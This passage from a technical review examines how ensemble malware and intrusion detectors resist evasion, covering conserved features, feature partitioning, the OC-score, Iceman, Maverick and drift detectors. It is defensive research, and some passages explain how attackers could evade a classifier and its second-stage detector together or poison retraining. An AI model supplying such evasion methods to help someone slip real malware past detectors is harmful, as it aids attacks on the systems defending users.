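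Training on altered vectors worked for the PDFrate imitations but gave the path-based detectors too little protection. To fix this, Tong and colleagues identified conserved features, which an attacker can't change individually without breaking the malware. They removed one object at a time from a malicious PDF and ran the rest in a sandbox. If the malware still worked, the feature for that object wasn't conserved. They tested the remaining features again by replacing each object with a harmless one, and combined the results from many files into a single list.

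The original Hidost had only eight conserved features, the later version had seven, and a yes-or-no version of PDFrate had four. Half of the original Hidost's conserved features involve JavaScript. Others, such as the path to the document's pages, are just as common in harmless files, so a conserved feature isn't necessarily a sign of malware.

When Tong and colleagues repeated the vector-based training without letting the simulated attacker change these features, the path-based detectors became robust to EvadeML. This is probably because the unrestricted attacker had been deleting the scripts that made the malware work, so the SVM was learning from "malicious" examples that could do no harm.

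The vector-based training also carried over better to other attacks. Detectors trained on EvadeML's own files stopped EvadeML but failed badly against some attacks they hadn't trained on. Detectors trained on altered vectors with the conserved features held fixed did well against every attack in the study, even one that disguised those features from the detector. Tong and colleagues found this last result surprising and didn't fully explain it.

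The lists may be incomplete. The malicious files came from the EvadeML collection and exploit only two software flaws, and malware that exploits another flaw may depend on other features. Tong and colleagues also left open how to define a conserved feature for counts and sizes, which make up much of PDFrate's feature set.

They also didn't test a voting ensemble, but the idea would apply to one. If a member's malicious vote depends only on conserved features, the attacker can't turn it. When more than a quarter of the members cast such votes, no working version of that malware can bring the vote below the usual uncertain band. But many harmless PDFs also contain scripts, so members that use only conserved features would raise many false alarms. Ordinary feature bagging is a weak substitute. If each member received a random 10% of Hidost's features, about 57% of the members would have at least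 one of the eight conserved features, but that feature might have little effect on a member's vote alongside about 600 others.

### Giving each tree its own features

An operator can also divide the features into non-overlapping groups and train each tree on a different group. Each feature then affects only one tree, so changing it can turn at most one vote. *Feature Partitioning for Robust Tree Ensembles and their Certification in Adversarial Scenarios* (Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues, 2020) applies this method to decision trees, and *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ₀ Adversarial Attacks* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2023) extends it to other kinds of ensemble members and to attacks on the training data.

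The guarantee follows from counting votes. If m of T trees vote malicious on a file, and the detector flags any vote score above L, the file stays flagged after any r changes to its features, where

r = m − ⌊L·T⌋ − 1

and ⌊L·T⌋ means L·T rounded down. Suppose 95 of 101 trees vote malicious. Under an ordinary vote, L is 0.5 and the attacker has to reduce the count to 50, which means turning 45 votes. The file is therefore safe against any 44 changed features. With L at 0.25, the attacker has to reduce the count to 25, so the file is safe against 69. For the ordinary vote, this agrees with Hammoudeh and Lowd's theorem, which sets the guarantee at half the gap between the two vote counts, rounded down. The same reasoning extends it to the lower edge of an uncertain band.

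These numbers hold regardless of what the attacker knows, how many queries they make, or how far they change each feature, which no other defence in this section offers.

In Smutz and Stavrou's best ensemble, by contrast, each of 100 SVMs used about 10% of the features, so a typical feature affected about ten votes. Even if all 100 SVMs voted malicious, five well-chosen changes might be enough to pass an ordinary vote, and eight to bring the malicious share of the vote below 0.25. An attacker might need even fewer, because about a dozen of PDFrate's 202 features would by chance be used by 15 or more SVMs. The earlier estimate of 7 and 13 changes assumed that the attacker chose features at random.

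When members share features, finding the largest number of changes that is certainly safe is NP-hard in general, according to Hammoudeh and Lowd. Calzavara and colleagues offer a quick, cautious estimate for forests. For each feature, they count the correct trees that test it on a given file's path. They then add the b largest counts to the number of trees that are already wrong. If the total is less than half the forest, no change to b features can alter the verdict. For malware, if the band's lower edge is at 0.25, the total only has to be less than three quarters of the forest.

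This estimate is accurate only if each tree uses a small share of the features. With five or more groups, it came within about five percentage points of the exact accuracy on a medical dataset when the attacker changed two features. With three groups, it guaranteed no accuracy at all, although the exact accuracy was 67%. Each of PDFrate's trees can use any feature, so the estimate would probably be poor for PDFrate too.

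### The cost in accuracy

The guarantee protects a file's original votes, so it helps little if the trees are often wrong. Each tree uses only some of the features and can't combine features from different groups. For example, a tree that has the font count but not the script count can't learn that scripts without fonts are suspicious.

Calzavara and colleagues measured the effect using the same collection of emails as Yang and Chen. To train more trees, they divided the features into random groups several times and grew one tree per group each time, which keeps each feature's share of the votes the same. Every ensemble had about 100 trees. The attack tried every change that could matter, to both legitimate emails and spam.

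| Features available to each tree | Accuracy, no attack | One feature changed | Two features changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, as in an ordinary random forest | 96% | 58% | 18% |
| Random 20% | 90% | 82% | 70% |
| One of 3 groups | 93% | 81% | 34% |
| One of 5 groups | 91% | 83% | 72% |
| One of 11 groups | 86% | 83% | 77% |

Changing two features was enough to ruin the ordinary forest's accuracy. Splitting the features into eleven separate groups preserved most of the accuracy under the same attack, but raised the error rate without an attack from 4% to 14%. That would be far too high for a detector handling 100,000 harmless documents. Giving each tree a random 20% of the features worked almost as well as five separate groups, so most of the practical benefit seems to come from limiting how many trees use each feature. Keeping the groups strictly separate mainly makes the protection easier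 to prove.

With a lower vote threshold, the same guarantee needs fewer feature groups. Suppose all the trees vote malicious on a file and the operator wants protection against any 30 changed features. A majority vote needs 61 groups, so that 31 trees still vote malicious after the changes. With a threshold of 0.25, 41 groups are enough, because the 11 remaining trees are just over a quarter of the total. Each tree can then use about 50% more features. Lowering the threshold still adds false alarms, so an operator would have to measure whether the better trees make up for them.

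Hammoudeh and Lowd's results, presented in 2024, show the same trade-off on larger problems. Their ensembles had 21 to 115 members, with neural networks for images and boosted trees for tabular data. The median guarantee is the number of features an attacker could change while leaving the prediction the same for at least half of the test cases, counting only correct predictions.

| Task | Features | Stronger setting: median guarantee and accuracy | Weaker setting: median guarantee and accuracy |
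|---|---|---|---|
| Small colour photographs | 1,024 | 13 features, 62.4% | 10 features, 75.0% |
| Handwritten digits | 784 | 12 features, 87.2% | 10 features, 96.1% |
| Temperature | 128 | 4 features, 76.1% | 1 feature, 85.3% |
| House prices | 352 | 3 features, 65.5% | 1 feature, 84.6% |

A temperature prediction counted as correct if it was within 3°C of the true value, and a house price prediction if it was within 15%. The guarantees on these two tasks are small, and their data, tables of mixed measurements, resemble PDFrate's features more than images do.

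The randomness in randomised ablation, the main rival method, does support a guarantee. The method hides a random selection of features, classifies what remains, and repeats this up to 100,000 times before counting the results. An attacker gains nothing by averaging over the random choices, because the defender has already done so. The method's median guarantees were 10, 10, 1 and 1 on the four tasks, and they hold with high probability instead of certainty. Separate groups gave stronger guarantees and took less than a hundredth of the time per prediction.

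Separate groups also limit some kinds of poisoning. If an attacker corrupts one feature in every training example, this can affect only the tree that uses that feature. But separate groups don't solve the retraining problem described earlier, because an attacker can write a file with misleading values for every feature and so affect every tree.

### Could PDFrate use separate groups?

Splitting 202 features among 101 trees would leave each tree with two. It seems unlikely that 95 of the trees would recognise a malicious PDF from pairs such as the title length and the number of font objects. Even with about ten features each, Smutz and Stavrou's SVMs flagged nearly every benign file. Splitting Hidost's features the same way would give each tree about 60, and splitting Drebin's would give each about 5,400, though many of Drebin's strings occur in very few apps and would be of little use to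 a tree.

Some detectors split their input into natural groups. The PDF ensemble mentioned earlier, for example, examines each main branch of a document separately. An attacker who can alter only some of the branches can't turn the votes of the classifiers that examine the others.

The number of changed features can also exceed the number of edits an attacker makes. Because PDFrate's features are linked, a guarantee against 69 changed features might cover only a few edits.

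The operator could get around this by grouping together the features that attackers can alter. If the 68 features that Mimicus could influence were spread over 68 different trees, the attack could turn 68 votes. If they were paired with one another, they would fill only 34 trees, and malware that started with 95 votes would keep at least 61 of 101, enough for an ordinary vote to catch it. This calculation still assumes that trees with two features can be accurate, and it would fail if an attacker found a way to alter features outside the 68.

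## Do detectors that look beyond the vote count do better?

The vote score doesn't show which members voted "malicious" or how each one reached its vote, so two files can get the same score for very different reasons. Several research groups have built detectors that use more of what happens inside the ensemble, partly to catch attacked inputs on which the members agree.

### Same votes, different leaves

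Suppose a forest has five trees with four leaves each. Leaves 1 and 2 vote benign, and leaves 3 and 4 vote malicious. All the benign training documents are either reports, which reach leaf 1 in every tree, or forms, which reach leaf 2 in every tree. Two new files arrive:

| File | Leaves reached, tree by tree | Vote score | Trees that differ from a report | Trees that differ from a form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
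| X | 1, 1, 1, 1, 3 | 0.2 | 1 | 5 |
| Y | 1, 2, 1, 2, 3 | 0.2 | 3 | 3 |

Both files have a mutual agreement of 0.6, so both fall outside the usual uncertain band. But X reaches the same leaves as a report in four of the five trees, while Y matches reports in two trees and forms in two others, which no training document did.

Devos, Perini and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Evasion Attacks in Deployed Tree Ensembles*, turned this difference into a number. They call the list of leaves an output configuration, or OC. To score a new input, they take the training examples that the ensemble classified correctly and that have the same label it has just given the input. They then find the closest match:

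OC-score = the smallest number of trees in which the input and any of these examples reach different leaves

The OC-score is 1 for X and 3 for Y, so a detector that flags scores above 2 would flag only Y.

The method relies on tree ensembles having far more possible combinations of leaves than a training set contains. For a dataset of 20,600 house prices with eight features, Devos and colleagues counted 385,214 possible combinations in an ensemble of only eight small trees. An attacker who changes a few features moves the input to new leaves in some trees but not in others, and the resulting combination probably matches no training example's. Devos and colleagues also prove that such inputs have higher scores on average, but the proof assumes most of what it needs to show, that few training examples have similar combinations.

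OC-score misses some of the same attacks as the vote count because it depends only on which leaves a file reaches. It stops changing once the file's feature values are past the trees' outermost cuts, and it can't detect malware hidden where the feature-extraction software can't read it.

### OC-score against plain disagreement

Devos and colleagues tested OC-score on eight public datasets, including house prices, digits and web spam but no malware. The models were random forests, boosted trees and GROOT forests, a type of forest trained to resist evasion. Each test mixed 2,000 ordinary inputs with 500 from each of four attacks.

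Two of the attacks, Kantchelian and colleagues' exact search and the leaf-by-leaf search described earlier, look for the smallest change that alters the label. The resulting inputs tend to land just across the boundary, where the ensemble has low confidence. The other two, Veritas and the Cube attack (which makes random changes and keeps those that help), usually produce confident wrong answers.

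One of the rival detectors was almost the same as the check that Smutz and Stavrou use. Its score is 1 − |2p − 1|, where p is the ensemble's probability for one class. If p is the vote score, this equals 1 − A. (The random forest software averages the class proportions in the leaves instead of counting whole votes, but the two numbers are usually close.)

The table gives the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that a random attacked input gets a higher score than a random ordinary one. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

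| Ensemble | Low-confidence attacks: OC-score | Low-confidence attacks: disagreement | High-confidence attacks: OC-score | High-confidence attacks: disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forests | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.76 |
| Boosted trees | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.63 |
| GROOT forests | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.70 |

Disagreement was slightly better at detecting attacks that stopped at the boundary, but much worse at detecting those that went further. This is good evidence that an attacker can make trees agree on a wrong answer.

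In *Adversarial Example Detection in Deployed Tree Ensembles*, an earlier version of the study, Devos, Meert and Davis (2022) report an extreme case from a dataset with five features. Ordinary inputs had an average mutual agreement of 0.98. Agreement fell to 0.32 for inputs with the smallest successful changes, but rose to 0.99 when the attacker could make changes five times the typical minimum. The trees then agreed more on attacked inputs than on ordinary ones, so flagging disagreement would have been worse than guessing. On two other datasets, however, disagreement among the trees of a random forest still revealed most of the larger changes.

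An operator could use both scores, since disagreement takes almost no computation and does well where OC-score is slightly weaker. Devos and colleagues compared the two scores but did not test them in combination.

A standard outlier detector, which looks for unusual feature values, did worse than either. Its AUC was only 0.57 on low-confidence attacks against random forests and 0.78 on high-confidence ones. An input with a small change stays close to ordinary data, even if it reaches very different leaves.

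A detector with an AUC of 0.95 could still be of little use in a malware scanner, because it might catch no attacks until it flagged 5% of ordinary inputs. That is about ten times the share of harmless network PDFs that PDFrate's University model scored above 0.25. In the 2022 version, OC-score detected more attacks than its rivals at nearly every false-alarm rate, but Devos and colleagues conceded that choosing a threshold might be difficult in practice.

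OC-score took less than 0.2 milliseconds per input on six of the eight datasets, compared with less than 0.01 for disagreement. Its running time grows with the number of trees and stored examples. On the largest dataset, keeping only 10% of the examples cut the time by 97% and hardly affected detection.

None of the four attacks tried to keep the OC-score low. Devos and colleagues expected better defences to lead to better attacks.

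### Detectors for networks and cars

Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani built two detectors to protect intrusion detection systems, which classify network traffic as attack or benign. They describe the first, Iceman, in *Fast Evasion Detection & Alert Management in Tree-Ensemble-Based Intrusion Detection Systems* (2024).

Iceman does most of its work in advance. For each correctly classified example, a verification program finds every nearby region where the ensemble would give the wrong label. Iceman stores the range of values that these regions cover for each feature, then measures how far a new input is from them:

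distance = the total importance of the features whose values lie outside the stored ranges

A low distance means that the input resembles a successful evasion. (The published formula adds up the features inside the ranges, but this seems to be a slip, because Iceman flags low distances.)

Storing each feature separately loses some information. Suppose one region covers 4 to 6 fonts and 3 to 5 pages, and another covers 10 to 12 fonts and 20 to 25 pages. A file with 5 fonts and 22 pages is in neither region, but both its values lie within stored ranges, so its distance is zero.

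Iceman also reverses the verdict on flagged inputs. It treats a flagged "benign" verdict as a probable missed attack with top priority, and a flagged "attack" verdict as a probable false alarm with lower priority. An attacker who knew this might try to make a real attack look like altered harmless traffic so that analysts would leave it until later.

Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani tested Iceman on two collections of network traffic and two of messages from cars' internal networks. The most an attack could change each feature varied from 0.01% to 0.5% of that feature's range. Half of the test inputs were altered. The rates below appear to refer to the final attack-or-benign verdict.

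| Dataset | Iceman: attacks detected | Iceman: false positives | OC-score: attacks detected | OC-score: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APA-DDoS (network) | 100% | 0% | 100% | 67% |
| CIC-IoT-2023 (network) | 99% | 4% | 97% | 3% |
| HCRL Survival Analysis (car) | 100% | 2% | 96% | 0% |
| CIC-IoV-2024 (car) | 100% | 0% | 50% | 26% |

Iceman was 5 to 115 times faster than OC-score, after 33 to 155 minutes of preparation. But the test may favour Iceman, because the verification program that built its regions also helped to generate the attacks. The study assumed an attacker who knew the features and the type of model but didn't target Iceman. It didn't compare Iceman with vote disagreement, though that comparison would be useful because disagreement does well against attacks that barely cross the boundary.

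In *Real-Time Evasion Detection in Tree Ensemble Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems*, Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani (2025) wanted to check every message on a car's network as it arrived. The faster networks carry about 8,929 messages a second, which leaves 112 microseconds for each. OC-score took about 6,300 microseconds on one car's data and 31,500 on another's. Their second detector, Maverick, again uses the lists of leaves.

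Maverick replaces OC-score's search with an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce its input. The autoencoder trains on the leaf lists of correctly classified examples, so it should reproduce familiar lists well and unfamiliar ones badly. Maverick adds up the differences between a list and its reproduction, counting no more than 1 per tree, and divides the total by the square root of the number of trees.

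Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani call this measure mathematically equivalent to OC-score. That holds for two lists of leaf numbers, where the measure is the number of mismatches divided by a constant. In the toy example, the distance to the nearest training document would be 1/√5, or 0.45, for X and 3/√5, or 1.34, for Y. But Maverick compares a list with the autoencoder's output, which may not match any training example, so the proof doesn't show that both detectors flag the same inputs.

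The two detectors performed almost equally well in the tests. On messages from a 2019 Ford, both detected every attack without a false alarm. On messages from a 2021 Genesis, Maverick detected 99.9% of attacks with a false positive rate of 0.1%, which would mean about nine false alarms a second on a fully loaded network. Maverick took 74 microseconds per message for the Ford and 56 for the Genesis, fast enough for both cars.

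The attacker in these tests trained a surrogate model on separate data and attacked the surrogate, without trying to evade Maverick. Again, the tests did not compare Maverick with vote disagreement.

Both studies used the Ford data, but OC-score had an AUC of 0.38 in the Iceman tests, worse than guessing, and 1.00 in the Maverick tests. The Iceman forest had 25 trees and the Maverick forest had 254. More trees allow a finer comparison, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference, since OC-score did well with 25 trees on CIC-IoT-2023. An operator would need to test OC-score on their own ensemble before relying on it.

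Some intrusion detectors may not need this kind of protection. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) reports that a random forest and a boosted ensemble still detected more than 99% of altered attack traffic, even when the attacker could make large changes within the study's limits. An exact search like Kantchelian and colleagues' also found the ensembles robust, so the result wasn't due to weak attacks. Iceman's test attacks succeeded with tiny changes, so robustness seems to depend heavily on the dataset and on which features an attacker can alter.

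### Hundreds of altered classifiers

In *A novel adversarial example detection method for malicious PDFs using multiple mutated classifiers*, Liu, Lou and colleagues (2021) observe that attackers usually build an evasive file against one particular model. Their system therefore runs the same file through many other models. According to Liu's conference talk, the system uses 700 "mutated" classifiers, made by varying the training settings of six kinds of model, including SVMs, decision trees and random forests.

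The prediction inversion rate, PIR, is the share of these classifiers that reverse the original model's verdict. The system flags a file labelled benign if

PIR > m · P

where P is the average rate for benign files and m is an adjustable margin. For example, if P were 2% and m were 3, the system would flag a file when more than 42 of the 700 classifiers called it malicious.

When the original model labels a file benign, every reversal is a malicious vote, so the PIR equals the vote score of the 700 classifiers. This method is therefore still a vote count. Unlike mutual agreement, it uses several kinds of classifier and sets its threshold from ordinary benign files.

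*The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) supports using varied classifiers. The experiment generated every input change that fooled the best tree in a set of small, similarly accurate decision trees, then tested the other trees on the changed inputs. The trees whose predictions differed most from the best tree's were the hardest to fool. A malicious vote from a very different classifier may therefore be more informative than one from a near copy, but the PIR counts both equally.

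Liu reported that every type of attacked PDF had a higher average PIR than benign files, but averages don't show how many benign files would exceed the threshold. Liu also reported that the system was somewhat slower than other detectors. Liu and colleagues say their method outperforms existing detectors, and the talk lists mutual agreement analysis among earlier methods with shortcomings. But Liu's method depends on attackers targeting one model. An attacker who knew about the 700 models could train a similar group and look for a file that fools most of them.

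An ensemble can also give dissenting members more influence without measuring disagreement. *Hardening behavioral classifiers against polymorphic malware* (2025) deals with malware that randomly divides its work among several threads (parts of a program that run side by side). Dividing the work this way reduced some models' accuracy to 50%. An ensemble trained on such malware, with a voting rule that favours the minority, reached 99.7% in the best case. The rule seems closer to a lower vote threshold than to an uncertain band, and the random division of work wasn't designed to evade it.

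### Attacking the classifier and the detector together

An attacker who knows about a second detector has to get a benign label without being flagged. For OC-score, both conditions fit into the integer program described earlier, which has a variable for every leaf. The attacker picks a benign training file and counts the trees in which the altered file reaches the same leaf. With T trees and a highest permitted OC-score of τ, the program needs one more constraint:

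number of matching leaves ≥ T − τ

The attacker can solve the program for several benign files and keep the result that needs the smallest change. In the Iceman tests, the best OC-score threshold for one 50-tree forest was 13, so an altered input would have to land in the same leaf as a benign example in at least 37 trees. If that example got no malicious votes, the altered input would get at most 13, a vote score of 0.26. At this setting, OC-score limits malicious votes about as strictly as the usual uncertain band, and it also requires most of the leaves to match. The attacker would need the training data or a good substitute. Nobody seems to have published such an attack, so it isn't clear how much harder it would be than evading the band.

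In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) tested attacks on a malware classifier combined with a drift detector, which looks for files that differ from the training data because software changes over time. The classifier was a neural network, not a voting ensemble. In most of the tests, analysts inspected the 500 files with the highest drift scores and blocked any malware they found. To succeed, a malicious file had to be labelled benign and stay out of those 500. In the Windows test, 6,212 files arrived in a month, so analysts inspected about 8% of them.

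The attacker knew 10% of the training data and used it to imitate either the classifier or the autoencoder behind the drift detector. The attack applied the same set of changes to all the malware. To keep the Windows programs working, it could change only 17 of the 2,381 features, and could only increase their values.

Against the classifier alone, the attack success rate rose from 78% to 100% as the limit on each change grew from a quarter of the feature's range to three quarters. But larger changes could make the malware easier to detect when the second detector was CADE, which measures how far a file lies from the centre of each class. Very large values made the malware unlike anything in the training data, so CADE ranked it among the most unusual files. This affected attacks aimed at an imitation of the autoencoder less than attacks aimed at an imitation of the classifier.

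The result was different with Transcendent, a drift detector that used distance from an SVM's boundary. Large changes aimed at the classifier worked better against it than changes aimed at the autoencoder. A file far from the boundary on the benign side can have a low drift score even if it resembles no benign file, and a single SVM's score is a poor warning for the same reason.

Like CADE, OC-score compares an input with training examples. This might make large, careless changes risky for an attacker, at least until the input passes the trees' outermost split thresholds.

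Yang and colleagues aimed each set of changes at one imitation. An attack that penalised detection by both at once, as He and colleagues did with their specialist networks, might be stronger. Even attacks aimed only at the autoencoder fooled the Windows classifier more than 95% of the time at the two largest limits.

Yang and colleagues attacked an autoencoder without administrative access by training their own. This casts doubt on Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani's view that an attack on Maverick's autoencoder is unlikely because the attacker would need such access.

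They also tested a poisoning attack in which the attacker added a pattern to benign files, let the operator retrain on them, and later added the same pattern to malware. Adding more poisoned files sometimes reduced the attack's success rate, apparently because the autoencoder had to distinguish the files from one another and moved them away from the crowded centre of the benign class. The poisoned files were harmless and correctly labelled, so an operator who retrains on flagged files can't rule out this kind of poisoning by checking labels alone.
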